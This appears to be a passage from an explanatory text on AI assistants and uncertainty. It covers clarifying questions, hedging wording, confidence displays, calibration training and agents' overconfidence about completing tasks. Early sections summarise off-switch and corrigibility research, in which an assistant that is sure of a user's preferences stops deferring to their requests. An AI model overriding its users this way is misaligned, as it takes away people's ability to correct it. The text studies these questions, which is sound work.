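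An assistant can also be wrong because it has never considered something the user cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that a robot obeys less than it should when its model of the person's preferences lacks relevant features, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant ones. An assistant that thinks the user cares only about speed and cost may treat "leave the old one running" as a slip, because neither speed nor cost explains it. The paper recommends that robots with approximate models err on the side of obeying, though not blindly, since a robot with a good model can improve on a fallible person's orders.

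Learning can also remove the protection. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, discuss an assistant that has learned all it can and has no doubts. If it has concluded that its user loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate won't change that conclusion. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when a person doesn't choose perfectly, a robot will defer to them only if it is uncertain.

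Two further objections apply even if the user and the assistant both reason perfectly. First, constant consultation is a burden. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. Second, the assistant may know something the user doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

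| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval but can't describe the code, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the version 1 code without asking and asks only about the version 2 code. If the assistant can say which code it has, the user can approve exactly the combinations that work, and the average rises to 2. Asking for approval without sharing what the assistant knows can therefore be worse than acting without asking, but asking and sharing that information is better than either.

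These objections are serious for anyone who wants a proof that a powerful system will always let people stop it. They weaken less the everyday advice that an assistant should ask the user when it is unsure about a preference, the user knows the answer, and a wrong guess would do real harm.

### Preferences that the user has not formed

The off-switch game also assumes that the user already has a preference to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. An assistant asked each of them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer, or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions outright. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so these figures don't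 show that people would stand by what they wrote.

Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of features from economics. People can state a preference about a search feature, like price, when someone asks. They need to see options before they can judge an experience feature, and they need some technical knowledge to judge a credence feature, as when choosing between two similar fabrics. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people.

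A user planning a migration may have no view on whether to use a phased or a single cutover. The assistant should instead describe consequences that most people can choose between: staff can't open any records on Sunday afternoon, or they can work throughout but the job takes two more days.

Current models seem poor at this kind of help. Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping benchmark in which simulated users learn what they want only if the assistant shows or explains the right things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences from the start. When users had to discover their preferences, they chose the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns with the model. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for any type of product in this condition. Some failures came from poor descriptions of the recommended items, and others from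 conversations that taught the user too little.

The best way to ask may also change during a conversation. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people preferred to answer questions about attributes early on and to react to specific items once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

Examples and explanations can steer the user as well as inform them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), drawing on philosophy and psychology, argues that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. If the assistant describes the Sunday outage first and in detail, the user may choose the slower plan for that reason alone. The assistant should still ask, since guessing also imposes a choice, but it should describe each option's drawbacks with equal care.

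### How clarifying questions affect checking

A clarifying question may make the user check the assistant's work less carefully, even when it gets a useful answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

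Each scenario had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. The lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it. For half of the participants, the assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts before answering. For the other half, it answered straight away and chose among the preferences at random.

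Each participant completed three scenarios. In one, the response met every requirement, and in the other two it broke one requirement. A flawed response might respect the wish to fit the lock oneself but mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the response while participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

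| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, flawed responses | 39% | 52% |
| Mean time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Mean time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Named the broken requirement, flawed responses | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. The formulas used earlier for advice give a d′ of 0.6 without questions and 0.7 with them, while c falls from 0.0 to −0.4. People who had answered questions were more willing to accept any response, but about as able as the others to tell good responses from bad.

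Some of that willingness was justified, because the responses matched people's preferences. The share of responses that led people to ask for a different option as a matter of taste fell from 19% to 11%. Someone who would have rejected a flawed plan because they disliked the hotel, without noticing the broken requirement, now had less reason to reject it. The rise from 39% to 52% for flawed responses therefore doesn't prove that people missed more flaws.

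The comparison within the group that answered questions is better evidence of misplaced confidence. When the flaw was in a part that a question had covered, these participants accepted 60% of responses and named the broken requirement in 23% of cases. When it was in the part that no question had covered, they accepted 43% and named the requirement in 37%. The figures for the uncovered part are close to those for people who got no questions, so the extra acceptance seems to be concentrated in the parts the assistant had asked about.

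Participants who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, so a designer who measured only trust and satisfaction would have seen only an improvement. Across both groups, even people who later said they had suspected a problem without identifying it had left the flawed paragraph unchanged 90% of the time.

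The experiment is limited because participants faced no consequences from the plans they accepted, and because two-thirds of the responses were flawed, far more than a good assistant would produce. If the acceptance rates carried over to an assistant that is right 95% of the time, then for every hundred responses, asking questions would lead people to accept about fourteen more correct ones and less than one more flawed one. Asking would still be worthwhile in most cases, but not if a single flawed response could destroy the customer records.

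### Being understood and being right

Zheng and colleagues explain the results partly through conversational grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. When someone asks a question and acknowledges the answer, both people then treat the matter as settled. A user who has told the assistant how they want the lock installed, and sees that choice in the reply, may feel that installation is dealt with. But the exchange established only what the user prefers, not that the bracket will arrive in time.

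The other explanation is that the tailored answer, rather than the question, made people less careful. The response followed the participant's choice in the parts the assistant had asked about but a random choice in the remaining part, which may have looked less considered and attracted more scrutiny. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who answered a question also received a response tailored to it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that both contribute. They add that people may have read faster because the questions had already introduced the topic.

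The difference matters for assistants that remember their users. If tailoring is the cause, an assistant that already knows a user's preferences could make them less cautious without asking any questions. Researchers could test this by tailoring some responses to preferences that people stated a week earlier.

### Keeping requirements in view

These results suggest three design choices for an assistant that has asked about preferences:

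- say what the user's answers did not settle;
- restate the fixed requirements;
- show how the result meets each one.

In the migration, if the user said on Friday that they want the old database kept running, the assistant could reply that they haven't said when to switch it off, and that it will leave it on until they decide. Its report on Monday could then list each requirement with the evidence, such as "The phone numbers are unchanged. I compared all 41,000 and found no differences."

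The evidence is probably the most important part of the checklist. Participants could see the one-week deadline on their screens and the two-week wait in the response, yet many didn't connect them. Repeating the deadline elsewhere might not have helped, whereas "Deadline: 7 days. Bracket arrives: 14 days" makes the conflict hard to miss. A tick beside "Installed within a week" could even do harm, since a model that failed to detect the conflict when writing the plan may fail again when filling in the checklist.

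Zheng and colleagues propose similar measures but didn't test them. These include showing which requirements the assistant has checked and ending with a question that sends the user back to those requirements. The closest test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studied prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's work on a writing task. People overlooked errors least often when the prompts concerned the AI's assumptions and most often when they posed "what if" questions. That difference was significant, but neither kind of prompt differed significantly from no prompt. Results from a puzzle task are more encouraging. People caught more wrong moves when the AI described exactly which piece it had placed, though that AI hadn't first asked about their preferences.

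Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the assistant run extra checks on the parts of its work that it asked about, because users are least likely to find mistakes there. This is untested too, but it suits delegated work best because it doesn't depend on how carefully the user reads the assistant's report.

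## When the facts may be wrong

Factual uncertainty can come from ignorance or from variation. If the assistant doesn't know whether the new database accepts the old phone field, the user can find out by checking. But the time the copy will take varies, and the user can only plan for that uncertainty.

The assistant's wording should show which kind of doubt it has. If it says "I'm not sure whether the new database accepts this field," the user knows that a check would help. If it says "The copy takes four to seven hours, depending on network traffic," the user can plan around that range. A vague hedge like "It should probably finish by morning" could mean that copying times vary, or that the assistant never looked up how large the database is. If both are true, the assistant needs to mention both: "Copies of this size take four to seven hours, but I couldn't see how large the attachments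 are, so this one may take longer."

### "Sure" and "chance"

English speakers tend to word the two kinds differently. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of the New York Times. They separated confidence statements, with words like "sure" or "certain", from likelihood statements, with words like "chance" or "probability". Speakers chose likelihood wording for 71% of statements about future events and 45% of those about past events. They chose it for 94% of predictions that rested on calculation or logic.

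Listeners notice the difference too. In another of the paper's studies, students compared one speaker who was "70% sure" of winning a poker tournament with another who saw a "70% chance" of winning. They tended to think that the first was thinking about their own skill and the second was thinking about the skill of all the players. Across ten such items, the participants in the main analysis made the predicted match 7.8 times on average, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

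The wording can also change which evidence people rely on. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to estimate how likely it was that a friend had worn a cap the day before. The students were given an impression of having seen the cap and the number of days a week the friend usually wears one. Those who completed the phrase "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to the habit.

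An assistant could follow the same convention, using "sure" for facts it may have wrong and "chance" for outcomes that vary. But the convention is only a tendency, and these studies were about people, not machines. It is safer for the assistant to state why it is uncertain, as in "I haven't found this in the manual," so that the user doesn't have to infer the reason.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

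How users judge an assistant that admits doubt depends on whether the assistant or the event seems uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, mostly sports results. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advice that contained a probability or a range.

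The table gives the ratings for different wordings, as reported in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and in an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | The same |
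| "The teams will score between 197 and 217 points" | No worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Worse |

When they had to choose, more than four in five people preferred an adviser who gave an event's approximate probability to one who flatly predicted the outcome. The blog post suggests that complete certainty about such events may not be credible.

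Given that explanation, the experiments give more support for using probabilities and ranges with outcomes that vary than with facts the assistant doesn't know. Everyone knows that a ball game can go either way, so a well-informed adviser would give a probability. But a database field's type is a fixed fact, and an adviser who says "There is a 57% chance that the database accepts it" may sound as if they haven't bothered to check.

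Ranges also make advice more persuasive, which isn't always good. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*. Participants made a forecast and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or another person. Some saw only the guess, and others also saw a range around it, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In all but one study, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always significant.

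The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice. A user may therefore accept "four to seven hours" more readily than "five and a half hours" even if the assistant invented both. Developers should check ranges against results, as they would any other stated confidence. If an assistant gives 90% ranges for copying times, nine in ten copies should finish within their ranges.

### Hedges in the answer itself

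When the assistant might be wrong about a fact, an unfavourable impression can be useful, because it may stop the user from accepting an error. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them using a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

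The grammatical subject may also affect how people interpret expressions of certainty. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) states its finding in its title. A first-person phrase presents a claim as the speaker's opinion, which the listener can discount. An impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear" can suggest that nobody else knows the answer either. If the assistant hasn't found something in the manual, "I'm not sure" is therefore more accurate and more effective. It works only if the assistant reserves it for doubtful answers.

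Without such cues, readers mostly judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better.

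The researchers then adjusted the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. The model's internal confidence contained information about its likely errors that its usual wording left out. Designers can therefore help users by improving the wording, even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

### Labels and percentages

An interface can also show confidence next to an answer instead of within it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several such indicators on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some answers came with a high- or low-confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or source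 icons with a sentence about how far the sources agree.

The confidence indicators barely affected how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as little. Whether people saw a label, a percentage or a sentence made no significant difference. Someone who took "30%" to mean that an answer was probably wrong would have rated it well below the low-confidence average.

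Accuracy did affect people's trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones, and the indicators no longer made a significant difference to it. A user who migrates a database on Friday may not find out for weeks whether the answer was right.

The study measured opinions about a screenshot, so a stronger effect on behaviour is possible. But its result fits what Warren and colleagues heard in eight interviews, where people disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

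"85% confident" is a poor message even if the number is perfectly calibrated. It is most dangerous for readers who think it means the assistant checked the answer. The assistant should explain what the number means: "About 85 in 100 answers like this one turn out to be right." It should also make clear whether it is giving an estimate or reporting a test. For example, "I tried five phone numbers and the database accepted them all" describes evidence that a percentage would leave out.

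What people say they want is a weak guide to which indicators will work. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by the same researchers, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence in health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday information. Yet asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Looking elsewhere online and reading the AI's sources were much more common.

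### Marks on words, steps or whole answers

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among twenty sound ones, so it seems sensible to mark the doubt as precisely as possible. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers written in advance by GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could also open links in the answers or search the web.

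Groups of 48 saw the same answers with different displays:

- no uncertainty information;
- one bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer;
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a central claim, the arguments for and against it, and an uncertainty score for each;
- a red background on uncertain words, darker where the model was less sure.

The word scores come from the probability the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote. If a word consists of n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its uncertainty is 1 − (p₁ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n). A word made of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has an uncertainty of 29%. This measures uncertainty about which word comes next, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the claim. If "physician" and "doctor" are about equally likely, the chosen word will appear in red even though either word would make the same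 claim.

The table uses the figures in the paper's running text, which differ by a few points from those in its results table. As before, d′ and c are calculated from the acceptance rates. A dash means the text gives no figure.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
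| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| d′ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| c | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | – | 31.8% | – |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | – | 24.7% | – |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

No format improved people's accuracy. Marking words made people agree with the AI significantly more, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. Since the AI was right exactly half the time, the gains and losses cancelled out. If these rates of agreement carried over to an AI that is right nine times in ten, marking words would raise people's accuracy from 79% to 84% only because they agreed with the AI more often. A designer who tested the display on an accurate AI might wrongly conclude that it had taught users to spot errors.

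Marking the reasoning steps hardly changed agreement, but people clicked links and searched the web significantly less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checks. The marking also left them less sure of their own answers and less well informed. The exact size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate click rates for right and wrong answers are both lower than the overall 31.8%.

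These results don't show that precise marking is bad in itself. The uncertainty scores were often too low for wrong answers, and the researchers left them uncorrected to reflect what current systems produce. A wrong passage with no red in it reassures the reader. Better scores might have the opposite effect. The displays also differed in more than precision. Only the diagram set out arguments for and against the claim, which may have made the answer look thoroughly examined.

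The finding also conflicts with the earlier experiment on law school questions, in which highlighting improbable words made people less willing to accept advice. People in that experiment had already given an answer that the AI contradicted, whereas the medical participants had no recorded first answer and probably knew too little to have a firm one. Someone with an opinion may treat red words as a reason to keep it, while someone without one sees mostly unmarked text. Either way, a designer can't assume that highlighting makes users more careful. It needs testing on people who know as little about the subject as the real users will.

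Marks may work better when they come with a reason and something to do. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that ranks doubtful passages, explains the concern about each one and suggests a response. In a test with 18 people who had limited time to check long answers, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than plain confidence cues did. The sample is small, but the approach addresses a problem with marking a word in red, which doesn't show the user what is wrong. A note such as "The manual covers version 8 and you have version 9, so test one record first" explains the problem and suggests a check.

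### Removing or blurring doubtful claims

The assistant can leave out a doubtful claim or make it less specific instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared these options in a study of 148 employees of one company. Each employee read four AI-written biographies of obscure people, then judged whether a statement about each person was true. About 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong, and the employees could check a linked Wikipedia page.

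One version of the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" highlighted the doubtful part about Paris. Another replaced that part with "[..]", and a third used the vaguer wording "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Statements judged correctly | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
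| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts blurred | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing or blurring the doubtful parts of an answer led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them, but not significantly better than leaving the answer unmarked. Both methods also increased trust, and people did not find the answers significantly less complete. One reason for the better judgements is that when a false statement no longer appears in the biography, nothing there supports it.

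However, the study assumed perfect knowledge of which facts were wrong. Human annotators had labelled every fact, and the researchers edited the blurred versions by hand. A real assistant would have to rely on its confidence scores. Suppose a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and the scores flag 80% of the wrong facts and 30% of the right ones, which is a realistic performance. Removing every flagged fact leaves 3 wrong facts and about 13 right ones. This cuts the error rate from 44% to 18%, but it also removes about six right facts, and the reader trusts what remains more than before.

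Blurring loses less, because a vaguer claim can be true when the precise one isn't. It suits background information such as "The old system dates from the early 2010s", but not a value that somebody has to act on. Someone configuring a database needs to know more than "some kind of text field". Blurring also hides the difference between ignorance and variation, since "The copy takes several hours" could be a vague version of a fact the assistant doesn't know or a fair summary of times that vary. When the user will act on the claim, the assistant should keep the detail and say that it hasn't confirmed it. If it leaves something out, it should mark the gap, as with the brackets in the removed version.

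### Why models hedge badly

All these displays depend on a model that can report its uncertainty, and two common practices train models not to. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model, or train on them directly, favour the version that guesses.

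Deducting points for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, the deduction is three points, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. But a model trained under this rule learns only when to answer, because a bare guess earns the same points as a carefully hedged one.

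A developer can reward accurate confidence by also scoring the model's stated confidence, c. The Brier score gives a penalty of (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. A model whose answers are right 60% of the time gets the lowest average penalty, 0.24, by stating 60%. If it claimed certainty, its average penalty would be 0.40.

The other practice is training on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to write similar answers. Raters who can't tell which answer is true have to go by how the answers sound. The experiments above suggest they will choose the more confident one, since people rated advisers who said "I'm not sure" lower and judged the same chatbot answer slightly more accurate when it carried a high-confidence label. Even a slight preference matters when it is repeated over many thousands of comparisons.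 It is hard to say how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from preferences and how much from tests, because developers usually use both.

### Training models to express the confidence they have

Some newer training methods aim to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence, which researchers call faithful calibration. Ordinary calibration compares stated confidence with how often the model is right. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If seven in ten answers agree, the model's stated confidence should be about 70%.

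Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained for this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives each sentence a confidence score.
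2. The program rewards answers whose scores match the model's internal confidence, with further rewards for accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct format.
3. The model predicts what share of its own scores match. If that prediction is F and the true share is G, its self-knowledge is Z = 1 − (F − G)².
4. Where an answer's match is better than average, the program multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z.

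Suppose 80% of the scores in a better-than-average answer match. If the model predicted 60%, Z is 0.96 and the program multiplies the advantage by 1.96. If it predicted 0%, Z is 0.36 and the multiplier is 1.36. Training thus favours faithful answers that the model also predicted would be faithful. Another language model can turn the scores into ordinary phrases that suit the reader.

The researchers trained each model on 2,000 factual questions and tested it on ten datasets, including mathematics. The table shows how closely each model's stated confidence matched its internal confidence, where 1 is a perfect match. The prompting and fine-tuning columns cover confidence expressed in words, and the last two columns cover confidence expressed as numbers.

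| Model | Before | Special prompt | Fine-tuning on hedged text | Reinforcement learning without step 4 | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Putting the numbers into words hardly changed the match, at 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5, a much larger model, reached only 0.61 even with the special prompt. The earlier fine-tuning had reduced Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38%, but with the full new method its accuracy was 57%.

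Faithful wording can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. If the assistant believes that the new database accepts the phone field and repeats this in all ten trial answers, it will faithfully report near-certainty and be wrong. The trained Llama model still answered only 41% of questions correctly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that people strongly preferred their hedges to those from the earlier fine-tuning, judging them more natural and helpful, but didn't test whether the hedges led readers to make better decisions. The studies of labels and highlights give some reason to doubt that they would.

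For a job that runs over a weekend, confidence scores may be more useful to the assistant than to the user. If the assistant is only 70% confident that the field type is compatible, it can check the manual or copy one test record before it converts 41,000 phone numbers.

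## When the assistant may not be able to do the task

During the weekend database migration, the assistant might convert 30,000 phone numbers correctly, then lose its place and write the next batch over the first. For a job like this, competence uncertainty is doubt about whether the whole sequence of steps will produce a working database.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses P(IS), "probability that I succeed", for the chance that a model succeeds at a task, such as fixing a bug by editing files, running commands and testing the result. It contrasts this with P(IK), "probability that I know", which earlier researchers used for questions of fact, such as what the capital of France is.

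### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose the migration takes 50 steps and the assistant has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. For an assistant with a 98% chance per step, it is 36%. A developer would struggle to tell the two assistants apart by testing single steps, even though only the first would usually complete the migration without an error.

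The errors may not be independent. If every step depends on the same belief about which version of the database is running, the steps succeed or fail together, and the chance that all are right is 99%. If no two errors ever occur in the same job, each of the 50 steps adds 1% to the risk, and the chance is 50%. So if the assistant knows only that each step is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right could be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

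A task can also succeed when some steps go wrong. An assistant that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, which raises the 61% to 78%. And long tasks often have many valid routes to the goal, so it may be unclear what a "correct" step would be. For that reason, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at step t by the final outcome:

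c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t),

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and h_t is everything that has happened so far. Before the first step, h_t contains only the instruction and whatever the assistant can see of the job.

### What models predict about their own work

Kaddour and colleagues tested such predictions with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A typical task required changes to about four files, and a solution counted as working if it passed automated tests.

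A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but couldn't run it. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code; during the work, it saw the unfinished attempt; and afterwards, it saw the proposed change. In another condition, the researchers told it to search the finished work for bugs before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
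|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the average estimates are far too high, and most of the errors are overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

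The models were also poor at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. For all three, estimates made before the work did this slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, even though they were based on less information. None of these differences is statistically significant, because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. Most of the AUROC scores are consistent with guessing.

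If the difference is real, the finished work may have misled the model by looking plausible. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and listed a wrong setting name as a possible problem. After seeing tidy code that used some name for the setting, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Estimates made during the work weren't much more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. Its confidence fell by 46 percentage points on tasks where it succeeded and 38 on tasks where it failed, so a rule to stop whenever confidence dropped sharply would have stopped some of its better attempts. GPT's falling confidence had no clear relation to the outcome.

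### Looking for bugs

The search for bugs sometimes found a real fault. In a task for an online library catalogue, an ordinary reviewer thought a one-line change looked plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for problems traced the new field through the program and found that a later function would leave it out of the results. It gave the change, which did fail, a 25% chance.

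This kind of review produced the best calibration for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual success across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

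But the instruction only made GPT more pessimistic overall. Its estimates fell by 11 points for successful work and 12 for failed work. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops for failed work suggest that these two models detected some faults, although the difference between the drops is not significant for either model.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't reliably help. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own work higher than Gemini's, but Gemini gave GPT's work an average of 91% and its own 72%. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those unanimous forecasts were right. A user who took their agreement as confirmation would usually have been misled.

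### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

An overconfident assistant could still make good decisions if it ignored its own estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models do this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract without penalty. Half the contracts were within its ability and half were beyond it, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

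The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. They usually accepted a contract only when their stated chance of success was above some threshold, and their choices were consistent with a preference for more money and less risk. They lost money because their estimates were too high. Even after eight contracts, about half of which they failed or would have failed, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

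The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline contracts more often. They earned much more by the ninth contract than by the first, although they had become only slightly better at recognising which contracts they could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and earned roughly nothing.

The models acted on their estimates, so correcting the estimates should improve their decisions. But the models' caution partly offset their optimism. A developer who corrected the estimates would also have to reset the threshold for accepting work, or the model might turn down jobs it could finish.

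The same researchers ran two other experiments. In one, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily.

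In the other, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 longer software repairs and gave an estimate after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Confidence rose in that experiment, which seems to conflict with the fall that Kaddour and colleagues found. The models and tasks differed, but who made the estimate may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy to look for signs of confusion in an unfinished attempt.

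### Later tests

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but later research has found the same bias. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three produced estimates above the actual success rate. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The scores still helped to rank tasks, but they needed correction before use as probabilities.

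*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on long, specialised tasks. On average, the agents overestimated their scores, but by less when they had more information about the task. When given a specialist model as a tool, they rarely declined to use it, even though it was worse than they were at astronomy questions. The same agent often finished a task in some runs but not others, so even a perfect forecaster could have given only a probability that it would finish.

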